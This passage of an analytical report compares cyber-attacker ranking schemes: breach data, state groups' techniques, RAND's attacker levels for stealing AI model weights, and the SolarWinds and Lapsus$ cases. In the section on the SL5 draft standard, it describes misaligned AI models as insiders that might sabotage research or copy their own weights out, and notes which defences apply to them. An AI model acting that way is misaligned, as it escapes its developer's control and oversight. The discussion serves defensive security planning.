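All four sources record more criminal attacks than state ones, which is consistent with the pyramid, but the size of the gap varies. They provide little evidence about the bottom of the pyramid, because organised criminals include some quite capable groups, and Verizon's and Maryland's data omit beginners whose attacks fail. The databases also count attacks, whereas the Board's pyramid was about attackers, and a single gang, such as the extortion group cl0p, can account for hundreds of victims.

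Attacker type and motive are strongly associated in the University of Maryland's data, but much of the association follows from how the types are defined. The university's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) defines a criminal as an organisation that breaks into networks "for financial gain" and a hacktivist as someone motivated by activism. *Cyber Attack Motivations* (2025) tested the association on 2,728 records of events from 2014 to 2024 and obtained a chi-squared statistic of 4,665. This corresponds to about 0.75 on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The study discarded about four-fifths of more than 14,000 records because at least one of the fields it needed was undetermined.

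### The techniques that state groups use

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) is the most careful test of whether techniques match tiers. It starts from MITRE's list of groups and draws on more than 500 public reports on attacks between 2008 and January 2020. Two researchers independently recorded the date of each campaign, how the attackers got in and which software flaws they exploited, and a third settled disagreements. The data cover 86 groups and 352 campaigns. Most of the groups work for states, but a few, such as FIN8, are after money.

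The reports mention no software flaw in 190 of the campaigns, or 54 percent. In these, the attackers typically sent an email that persuaded someone to open a file or give up a password. In 119 of the other 162 campaigns, the attackers used only flaws that were already listed in the US government's public vulnerability database. In the remaining 43, or 12 percent of the total, they used at least one flaw before it was listed. Some of these 43 may not have involved a zero-day, because the vendor sometimes knew about the flaw or had already fixed it.

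Spear-phishing appeared in 252 campaigns, or 72 percent, although the Board gave it as the example for Tier II. Supply chain attacks, which the Board reserved for Tier V and above, appeared in five campaigns. Smaller studies that Di Tizio and colleagues cite had similar findings. In one, which covered 93 reports on 66 groups, spear-phishing was the main way in. A review of 2025 by the security firm Cisco Talos, as summarised by TechNadu, found that state groups from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran relied heavily on similar methods to break in, despite their different aims.

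About 35 percent of the groups exploited flaws that other groups also used, and only eight used flaws that no other group in the data had exploited. Attackers first used roughly 40 percent of the flaws before the flaws were published. Other groups used many of those flaws in campaigns months later, which helps explain why so few campaigns involved a new one.

If state groups mostly use known flaws, ordinary patching should stop some of their attacks. Di Tizio and colleagues simulated this for campaigns against five common products, including Microsoft Office and Adobe Flash Player:

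| Update policy | Updates over 12 years | Campaigns that could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Install every update at once | 360 | 22–58% |
| Install every update a month late | 357 | 58–64% |
| Update only for published flaws, a month late | 44 | 61–67% |
| Install every update seven months late | 337 | 86–88% |

The reports rarely gave exact dates, so the lower figure assumes that an update arrived before any attack in the same month, and the higher figure assumes that the attack came first. Under the first assumption, a month's delay raises the probability of a successful attack from 22% to 58%, which makes the odds nearly five times higher.

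Updating software immediately could therefore have blocked 42 to 78 percent of these campaigns. The true benefit would probably be smaller, because an attacker who finds one flaw closed may try another or send a phishing email, which the simulation doesn't account for. Even so, the result suggests that a company facing a state needs prompt updates as well as any exotic defences.

### Criminals with new flaws

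Verizon's data on how intruders first get in cover all types of outside attacker:

| Way in | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Using stolen passwords | 22% | 13% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Pretexting, such as a phone call with a false story | Not counted separately | 6% |

Some of the fall in stolen passwords comes from the new category for pretexting. Without that category, the 2026 figure would have been 16 percent. Intruders misused passwords in 39 percent of breaches when later stages of the attack are also counted.

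Software flaws have thus become the most common way in for attackers, most of whom are criminals. Many of these flaws are old. Verizon examined the American government's list of flaws known to have been exploited and found a large group that attackers used almost every day. About 80 percent of that group had been registered before 2024. Attackers have plenty of time to use the listed flaws, since organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of those in their systems and took a median of 43 days to do so.

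But criminals also use zero-days. In 2025 the ransomware group Qilin and groups linked to China both exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a widely used business program, weeks before its disclosure. An investigator who saw only that exploit could not have told whether the attacker was a criminal gang or a group linked to China. Verizon also cites an analysis in which attackers had used 29 percent of the listed flaws before public disclosure that year. Zero-days are therefore too common among criminals, and too rare in state groups' recorded campaigns, to distinguish the two.

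### EternalBlue

Techniques also spread from strong attackers to weaker ones. The National Security Agency had an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker run code on another machine over the network without anyone opening a file. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

In May, WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from one unpatched computer to the next, encrypting files as it went. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June, NotPetya spread inside networks with EternalBlue and stolen passwords, after its Russian operators had entered Ukrainian companies through a tampered update to accounting software.

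Under the Board's definitions, discovering this flaw and writing the exploit required at least a Tier IV team. After April 2017, a Tier I attacker could download the finished code. A company that had prepared for everything a Tier I attacker could do in 2016 would have had outdated defenses a year later unless it had installed the patch, even though no attacker had become more skilled. Smartcard evaluators lower an attack's score once the method becomes public, which accounts for this kind of change better than a fixed list of techniques for each tier.

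NotPetya also combined techniques from opposite ends of the scale. Its attackers tampered with a supplier's update, which fits Tier V, but they used a second-hand exploit, EternalBlue, for a flaw that already had a patch. Di Tizio and colleagues knew that several groups had exploited this flaw, but left it out of their comparison because they could not date the attacks. Their figures therefore probably understate how much groups have in common.

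AI tools may spread techniques in a similar way. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, gave Verizon data on 793 attackers it had caught misusing Claude. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, most of which already appeared in dozens of existing malicious programs. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a rare technique. Verizon concluded that AI had so far mainly helped attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. It thought defenders had to keep up with faster attacks but did not yet need to reinvent their defences. The data cover only attackers Anthropic caught, and Verizon warned that its assessment might soon be obsolete.

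### Do higher tiers do more harm?

The evidence on harm comes mostly from individual cases, because Maryland began coding the severity of disruption only with events from 2025. State attackers are responsible for some of the worst cases. Harry and colleagues call NotPetya one of the most damaging operations on record, and Cisco Talos reports that North Korean attackers stole $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in a single 2025 theft.

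Ransomware can do harm on the same scale. A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for five weeks, affected about 5,000 other organisations and cost an estimated £1.9 billion. Verizon calls it the most economically damaging cyberattack in British history. The retailer Marks & Spencer lost an estimated £300 million in another ransomware attack that year.

Most extortion is much smaller in scale. In Verizon's data, 69 percent of ransomware victims refused to pay, and the median payment was $139,875. The Jaguar Land Rover loss was so large because the factories stopped for weeks and thousands of firms depended on them. The length of an outage can matter more than the attacker's skill, so a company might reduce its worst losses more by practising its recovery than by working out the tier of its most likely attacker.

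Comparing attackers by these financial losses, however, makes spies look less harmful than they are. An accountant can estimate the cost of a stopped factory, but can't easily estimate what a country loses when a rival reads its diplomats' messages for five years.

### Attacks missing from the databases

An attack enters Verizon's data only if it succeeds, someone notices it, the record contains enough detail, and a contributor obtains it, as the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains in an appendix to the 2026 edition. Ransomware appeared in 48 percent of the recorded breaches, which does not mean that a company has a 48 percent chance of suffering it.

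Detection is the step that most distorts the comparison between criminals and states. An extortionist has to tell the victim to get paid, while a spy tries to stay hidden. Suppose criminals and states each carried out 1,000 intrusions, and victims noticed 90 percent of the criminal ones but only 15 percent of the state ones. The database would contain 900 criminal cases and 150 state cases, or 86 and 14 percent. That is close to Verizon's result, even though both groups carried out the same number of intrusions. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so the recorded shares don't show how many intrusions states carry out.

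Attribution introduces a different error. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, investigators start with an attack's techniques and malware, then look for corroboration from other sources. If advanced malware makes them more likely to suspect a state, they will more often leave state groups' simple attacks unattributed or blame criminals for them. This would make state groups look more sophisticated than they are. Di Tizio and colleagues found mostly simple techniques despite this possible bias, which makes their result more convincing.

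The mix of sources also affects which attackers appear in the data. A firm that sells to ministries will see more spies than one that sells to shops. Di Tizio and colleagues cite a comparison of two paid intelligence services in which the technical traces listed for the same 22 groups overlapped very little. When Maryland added news in more than 65 languages in 2025, the American share of its recorded events fell from 48.8 to 36.9 percent. Harry and colleagues think the drop probably reflects better coverage of other countries.

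Ransomware groups also inflate their victim counts by reposting old breaches and inventing new ones to look successful. Verizon compared the victims that groups had announced with payments to the groups' cryptocurrency wallets, and found that the median group had received payments from only about 9 percent of the victims it claimed. Many real victims refuse to pay, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the others were invented.

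### The reply that the best operations stay secret

Someone who believes in the top tiers can reply that the best operations never become public. If so, a database full of phishing emails covers only the attackers who got caught, and does not disprove the claim that a Tier VI state has far better methods.

Verizon accepts that classified breaches are less likely to reach its data. Even operations that become public often do so late. Di Tizio and colleagues attribute the drop in their 2019 and 2020 figures partly to delays in public reporting.

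But secrecy does not support any particular estimate of what top-tier attackers do or how often. If no observation could count against such an estimate, it needs evidence from other sources. There is good evidence that very capable attackers exist, including Project GUNMAN and the leaked NSA exploits, which came to light through intelligence and leaks rather than breach counts. Evidence about how often such attackers strike is much weaker.

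Undiscovered campaigns also do not change the finding about techniques. Di Tizio and colleagues documented hundreds of campaigns in which groups called advanced got in by ordinary means. A company with valuable turbine designs thus has good reason to fix known flaws quickly, even if it expects a state to attack. It cannot decide from breach statistics whether it also needs protection against tampered chips. For that, it would have to consider what its designs are worth to a foreign government and what intelligence agencies can tell it.

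## How RAND's framework for AI model weights ranks attackers

A company deciding whether to prepare for the strongest attackers must first consider what it owns and who would want it. Developers of frontier AI own model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), ranks the operations that might steal them into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which lists the defences that should withstand operations at that level.

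### Why a thief wants the weights

A frontier model's weights are the product of huge amounts of computing, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs. He still needs computers to run the model, but in 2024 generating about 750 words of text cost less than half a cent. He also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but he may be able to infer it from the weights. Once the model runs on his machines, the developer can't monitor what he does with it or refuse his requests.

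Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Many employees need to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Training data often come from public sources. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so it is easier to notice someone taking a copy, and most employees can use the model without read access to the weights.

RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked irreversibly by 2024. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it did not distribute unreleased weights outside OpenAI and Microsoft. RAND leaves out models whose developers deliberately publish the weights, because guarding one copy achieves nothing when anyone can download another.

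### Five levels of operation

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure | Professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
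| OC3, outsiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies |
| OC3, insiders | Fewer resources and less expertise than the outsiders | – | – | Significant access to sensitive resources | A disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
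| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

RAND also gives each level a title, such as "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" for OC3, but it treats the titles only as examples and classifies attackers by each level's definition.

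The levels classify operations, so one attacker can appear at several of them. A skilled gang that attacks targets indiscriminately across the Internet is running an OC1 operation, but the same gang may be running an OC3 operation if it spends months on one developer. RAND estimates that each of the top states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Classifying operations avoids a problem with the Defense Science Board's tiers, where a strong attacker using simple tools looks weak. However, a developer has to guess how much effort an attacker will commit, even if it knows who the attacker is.

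The budgets cover only the operation. At OC4, $10 million for 100 people working for a year is $100,000 each, which would pay for little beyond salaries. That is enough because the infrastructure already exists and somebody else has paid for it. For the same reason, RAND warns against judging a state's options by the full price of an attack. A new exploit for the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that keeps a stock of exploits can use one several times.

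### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government specialists in national security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats.

With experts' help, RAND listed 38 "attack vectors", ways of getting closer to the weights. A vector qualified if RAND found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several testified to real cases that were not public.

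The experts then estimated how likely a single operation at each level would be to carry out each attack against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 percent. An attack succeeds if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if he needs other attacks to finish the job. These are six of the 38 results:

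| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and using a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Tampering with services or equipment the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
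| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

The last column applies RAND's rule for turning scores into defences, which places a measure against an attack in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, and at SL3 RAND asks for a programme to detect disloyal insiders. Getting an agent hired first scores above 1 at OC4, and at SL4 RAND recommends that people with direct access to the weights undergo checks matching those the United States applies to people who work with nuclear weapons.

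By RAND's published scores, ten attacks count as feasible at OC1, five more at OC2, fourteen more at OC3, eight more at OC4 and one more at OC5. A defender therefore has the most new attacks to stop when moving from SL2 to SL3. RAND's counts are inconsistent. Its text gives eight attacks that are infeasible up to OC3 but feasible above it, its table has nine, and its overview mentions "about a dozen" that only states could carry out.

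RAND revised each set of defences through repeated consultation with the experts, and some measures ended up at a different security level from the one the rule implied. For example, zero-days score 2 at OC2, but a second independent layer of defence, one of the main safeguards against them, starts only at SL3.

### What the scores can support

An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed. If five operations each had a 20 percent chance of success and their results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts add up, but its rule doesn't account for the number of attempts. If hundreds of amateurs will try an attack, a defence against it may be needed at an earlier level than the rule assigns.

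The scores also assume a poorly defended victim, so they cannot show that a company at SL4 would withstand an OC4 operation. That claim depends on the experts' judgement of the defences as a whole, which nobody has tested against real operations of that size.

RAND's scores reflect both whether an attacker could succeed and how likely it would be to try, given the costs and risks. This may explain why an armed break-in scores only 1 at OC3. But the low score is hard to justify, because RAND counts well-resourced terrorist organisations at OC3 and says each score represents the attacker at that level most capable of the attack.

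The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They differed little over ordinary digital attacks, such as exploiting software or stealing passwords, but widely over break-ins, supply chains, eavesdropping and the recruitment of employees. They especially disagreed about large stocks of zero-days and about side channels, which reveal secrets through such things as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. On attacks specific to AI, most experts agreed only that the uncertainty was large. They generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

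Secrecy probably explains much of the disagreement about states. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Breach databases lack the evidence these experts have, but outsiders can't check it, and it may come from very few people, because most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion and prints no range, so readers can't tell which scores the experts disagreed about.

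RAND also disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not carry out an attack it had already carried out. This is sensible, but it tends to push scores up, because public evidence can hardly ever disprove the opposite claim, that a group could carry out an attack.

### What each security level demands

At SL1, a developer mostly relies on modern devices, established cloud providers and standard security products. SL2 means applying industry best practices everywhere. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

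SL3 adds the insider programme and allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights. It also requires two independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight.

At SL4, hardware must limit how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. RAND suggests a yearly cap of perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights. A thief who took over the entire outgoing connection would then need 20 years to copy the model.

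At SL5, the weights stay either on a completely isolated network or inside tamper-proof hardware that can run the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no existing example of such hardware. It says systems at the four lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers.

### Borrowing and resemblance

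RAND acknowledges several older schemes. In the chapter that defines the levels, it lists funding, expertise, number of people, existing access and infrastructure as attributes on which attackers vary, and cites the STIX 2.0 standard as describing some of them. RAND combines the five attributes in one scale, while STIX keeps skill and resources in separate fields.

The chapter on security levels cites IEC 62443 and FIPS 140-3 as standards that emphasise concrete requirements over flexibility, and describes RAND's lists of defences as closer to that approach. RAND shares their general method, but its levels don't correspond to theirs. "SL3" at an AI developer requires different protections, against differently defined attackers, from "SL3" in a water company's IEC 62443 plan.

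For insider threat programmes, RAND refers readers to the CERT programme's guide. RAND says MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue influenced how it organised the attack vectors, though it decided against using ATT&CK's categories. RAND also wants the tamper-proof hardware at SL5 to meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", which appears to be a mistake because that standard has only four levels.

RAND's levels resemble the Defense Science Board's tiers, but the evidence here does not show that RAND based its levels on them. Neither the chapter that defines the levels nor the one on methods mentions the Board. The Board may have influenced RAND indirectly through STIX, whose sophistication scale repeats much of the Board's wording. But RAND cites STIX for attributes and does not say that it took any ranks from it.

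The two ladders also differ in substance:

| | Defense Science Board, 2013 | RAND, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An attacker | One operation |
| Cost | The investment needed to reach a tier, up to billions of dollars | The budget of one operation, from $1,000 to $1 billion |
| Insiders | No tier of their own | OC3 |
| Supply chain attacks | Tier V and above | Possible from OC2, likely to succeed from OC3 |
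| Bribery and blackmail | Tier VI | Likely to succeed from OC3 |

RAND treats suppliers and bribery more realistically, because it rates how hard an attack is instead of assigning the technique to states. A criminal gang can also insert malicious code into a software package that the developer uses. RAND's scores estimate whether an attack would succeed if someone tried it against a poorly defended company, so they are consistent with the rarity of supply chain attacks in the campaigns that Di Tizio and colleagues studied.

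### Insiders and crime syndicates in one level

OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders. A syndicate has ten experienced professionals but no access, while an insider may have a great deal of access but little skill. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

RAND ranks other operations by the attackers' capabilities, but it places insiders at OC3 because of what defenders have to spend. It says that defending against insiders costs about as much as defending against the other attackers at OC3, but gives no figures. It also says that the two sets of defences only partly overlap and that SL3 includes both. If so, SL3 must cost more than defending against either type of attacker alone.

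Suppose a small developer trusts its network security but has just had a bitter dispute with its research staff. It might sensibly start with SL3's measures against insiders, such as limiting who can copy the weights and requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code. A manager who treated SL3 as a single step might delay them until the company could afford the rest.

The threat also depends on how the employer controls access, as it did with the insiders in CERT's cases. If the developer follows RAND's advice and lets only 20 people copy the weights, most of its researchers become much weaker attackers.

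The grouping is easier to defend as a planning tool. A developer that reaches SL3 has dealt with both kinds of OC3 attacker and does not need to know which to expect. The Board similarly paired its tiers because the same response suited both tiers in a pair. "OC3" is misleading as a description of a threat, because a defender cannot tell from the label whether to look for stolen passwords or an unhappy colleague.

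### RAND's case for a single scale

RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies attackers, who vary in several ways at once. A lone expert who spends three years looking for a flaw matches OC1 in team size but perhaps OC5 in time spent. RAND advises readers to choose the level that best fits a particular operation, then adjust their defences wherever the scores do not match the threat they expect.

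RAND's main argument for simplifying is that developers and governments need a common vocabulary. By 2024, several AI companies had published policies that tied stronger security to more capable models, often by naming the attackers that a model should be protected against. Without shared levels, two companies could both promise to resist "sophisticated attackers" and build very different defences. RAND accepts such differences when a company mainly risks its own money, but considers them a problem when a theft could harm the public.

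This is a good argument for shared levels, but a weaker one for combining the attributes into a single number. NIST gives organisations a common vocabulary while keeping three separate scores. However, a single number is easier to put into a promise, and RAND publishes the 38 rows of scores behind it, so readers can see which attacks each level covers. RAND also warns that predefined requirements can distract a company from its particular needs, and says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

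### The same attackers and a different target

Two years later Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied RAND's levels to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train. They kept the definitions of OC1 to OC5 word for word and created five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely, and listed 44 attack vectors.

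A technique is harder to keep secret than a file of weights because it may exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of dozens of people. A researcher can reveal an important technique in a few sentences of conversation. But a thief needs computing power, data and engineers to benefit from a technique, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

The experts in the 2026 study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. In the 2024 study, all five attacks of this kind, including bribery and extortion, scored 1 for both OC1 and OC2. Much of the difference probably comes from the target and from what counts as an attack, rather than from any improvement in amateurs' abilities. The 2026 category includes information from former employees and careless remarks in conversation, which require very little of the attacker.

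The two sets of scores are also not strictly comparable. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the experts' yes-or-no answers and converted them to a five-point scale, so a high score may mean that most experts thought an attack feasible, whereas in 2024 it meant that the attack would usually succeed.

Even so, the change shows that attacker rankings such as the OC levels describe an attacker's means, and that what those means achieve depends on the asset. An operation with $1,000 and one person is equally small in both studies, but it threatens a conversation much more than it threatens a guarded server. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect that a company might choose level 4 protection for its weights and level 2 for its techniques.

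The main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few employees have all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of sharing research only with those who need it. By ISL5 no one may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, remote work on these techniques is forbidden, and employees may have to live on site. The experts again agreed most about the lower levels. At the top, some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential.

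### The SL5 standard and misaligned models

RAND's top level has since become the basis of a draft standard. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) use the OC5 figures to describe the adversary, including the 1,000 people and the $1 billion. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists. The draft is dated March 2026, and the task force posted it as a paper in May. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

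The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. The task force thinks that, without extra effort, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches that level. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models.

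The draft relies openly on older standards. Thiergart and colleagues present it as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. They require FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or better for devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and take much of the building design from American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. RAND's subject was theft, but the draft also covers sabotage and loss of service.

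The draft ranks insiders separately, using five sensitivity levels based on what each employee can access. Employees at the lowest level get basic checks. Only those at the highest level may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. This suits insiders better than ranking them alongside outside attackers, because it measures their access. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a determined state, and they list whether government help is needed as an open question.

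The draft also counts AI models as insiders. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might sabotage research or copy its own weights to an outside computer. The draft calls this "a distinct form of insider threat". It contains no defences specific to such models yet, on the grounds that many defences against states would also work against them. For example, a cap on outgoing data slows the removal of the weights whether a spy or the model is sending them.

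A misaligned model would fit poorly in RAND's OC3, where insiders have access but much less expertise than a crime syndicate. The draft's main case is a developer whose models do most of its AI research. A misaligned model there could have an employee's access and the technical skill of a large team. Several defences against human insiders would also be useless, because a developer cannot run a criminal record check on a model or deter it with the threat of prosecution.

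*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) finds the same gap in American government programmes. They define insiders as people, so they may not cover models that agencies already use. The paper suggests that models may therefore pose a higher risk than human employees. The missing safeguards are a fair reason for concern, but whether models pose a higher risk also depends on how often they misbehave and what they can access.

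### From novices to APTs in rules on misuse

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), written for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, covers a similar range of attackers but addresses a different problem, the use of AI models to carry out cyber attacks. It advises companies to state which attackers they have in mind, from novices to advanced persistent threat groups. It recommends established tools such as ATT&CK for describing an attack but, unlike RAND's framework, doesn't give headcounts or budgets for the attackers.

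Some companies use the attacker's skill to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Amazon's threshold covers help for a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking. Microsoft's "high" threshold covers low-to-medium-skilled attackers, and part of its "critical" threshold covers experts with plenty of resources who attack well-protected targets.

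Microsoft is unusual in this respect. The Forum observes that company policies generally set no thresholds for APT groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. It reasons that highly skilled groups may gain less from a model's help. RAND focuses mostly on these groups because it is concerned with who could steal a model, while the companies' policies deal with who would become more dangerous by using one.

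RAND defines its attacker levels by people, time and money, and a capable model can replace some of all three. If a model did the work of several experienced professionals, one person with $10,000 could run an operation with much of the strength of OC3, though the 2024 figures would place it at OC2. RAND said that its scores described feasibility at the time and that some could change substantially. A developer using them now should first check the low scores at OC1 and OC2, because the SL1 and SL2 defences leave out the attacks that received those scores.

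## Two intrusions classified under every scheme

The SolarWinds compromise of 2020 and the Lapsus$ intrusions of 2021 and 2022 are a good test of the schemes because the attackers had little in common. Russia's foreign intelligence service ran the SolarWinds operation, while Lapsus$ was a loose group that included teenagers. Yet both broke into organisations that had spent heavily on security, and both sometimes got in through a supplier.

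### SolarWinds

The Texas company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Intruders were in the company's network as early as January 2019, according to its chief executive, cited in the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). They hid malicious code in Orion's updates, which SolarWinds then sent to its customers as usual. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a tampered update. The intruders went further into only a small share of them, mainly to spy. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in this smaller group.

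The security firm FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020, almost two years after the first known intrusion, while investigating a theft of its own tools. On 13 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to take protective steps. Three days later the White House's National Security Council activated a group to coordinate the response, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The government later confirmed that the intruders were from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

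### Lapsus$

The main account of Lapsus$ is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The board, a panel of American officials and industry specialists, consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals and about 130 public sources.

Lapsus$ was based mainly in Britain and Brazil and had eight to ten known members in April 2022. Its members bought stolen passwords, persuaded help desks to reset accounts, and took over victims' phone numbers to receive login codes. They advertised for insiders, offering phone company staff up to $20,000 a week. They announced their attacks on the messaging service Telegram, where they polled tens of thousands of followers on whom to attack next.

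The group published about 37 gigabytes of source code from more than 250 projects at one technology company. Brazil's health ministry lost its website, several internal systems and its vaccination records in December 2021. In March 2022 police in London arrested seven people. Lanterman (2023) reports that a court later found an 18-year-old from Oxford to be a member, and that he had leaked clips of an unreleased game while breaking his bail conditions.

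Some of the review board's findings may not apply to Lapsus$ itself. Lapsus$ members also worked with other groups, and analysts disagreed about who had done what, so the board studied a wider class of attackers and did not try to attribute each attack to a group. Several victims declined to take part in the review. The lists of stolen data combine press reports, victims' disclosures and the attackers' own claims.

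### The two cases side by side

| Scheme | SolarWinds | Lapsus$ | What depends on hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board tiers | V, perhaps VI | Between I and II | Both ratings, which rest on what investigators found |
| NIST capability | Very High (10) | Moderate (5) | Lapsus$, which might have scored Low (2) before its successes |
| NIST intent | Moderate (5) or High (8) | Low (2), but Very High (10) at the health ministry | The ministry's score, which rests on the damage done |
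| NIST targeting | Very High (10) for chosen victims, Very Low (0) for most customers | Moderate (5) or High (8) | Which Orion customers the attackers would choose |
| Government typology | State (Russia), for espionage | Criminals, thrill-seekers or hacktivists | The Russian attribution, which became formal in April 2021 |
| Rogers's hacker types | Information warrior | Cyber-punk | The Lapsus$ members' ages and habits |
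| Intel's threat agents | Data Miner, with a government's resources | Sensationalist or Mobster | Which motive mattered most |
| Security firms' names | Midnight Blizzard (Microsoft), APT29 (Mandiant), COZY BEAR (CrowdStrike) | Strawberry Tempest (Microsoft) | The link between each name and these attacks |
| RAND's levels | OC4 or OC5 | OC2, or OC3 with a bribed employee | Everything, because RAND published the levels in 2024 |
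| Common Criteria attack potential | No score for the whole operation | 3 or 4 points for one common step | Which weakness the attackers would use |
| CERT's insider classes | No known insider | Fraud, for bribed staff only | Which employees would accept money |

### Tiers and levels

SolarWinds fits the Defense Science Board's Tier V closely, because the attackers planted a flaw in Orion, a commercial product, before it reached the customer. Tier VI also requires the ability to run many such operations alongside other military and intelligence work. Russia's intelligence service may well have that ability, but the Orion updates alone do not establish it.

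Lapsus$ fits neither Tier I nor Tier II well. The attackers the review board studied generally used well-known tools that other people had built, and researchers saw no zero-days. That suggests Tier I, but Tier I attackers also rely on others for their plan, and Lapsus$ made its own. Tier II is for people who build tools. The "intermediate" level in STIX describes Lapsus$ better than either tier, because it covers attackers who use existing tools well and plan for themselves.

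Classifying Lapsus$ by its techniques could place it much higher. The Defense Science Board mentions bribery only at Tier VI and supply chain attacks only from Tier V up, and Lapsus$ offered bribes and went through suppliers. In one case from January 2022, an attacker took over a support contractor's computer to reach a service provider and, through it, the provider's customers. The attacker used access that the contractor already had, whereas the Russian service altered the product itself. "Supply chain attack" covers both, so the term is a poor guide to how hard an attack was.

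SolarWinds falls between OC4 and OC5 on RAND's scale because nobody outside Russia knows what the operation cost. It lasted longer than the year RAND allows for OC4. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in February 2021 that more than 1,000 engineers had probably worked on it, and RAND's figure for OC5 is 1,000 people. But Smith was estimating from what Microsoft, one of the victims, had seen.

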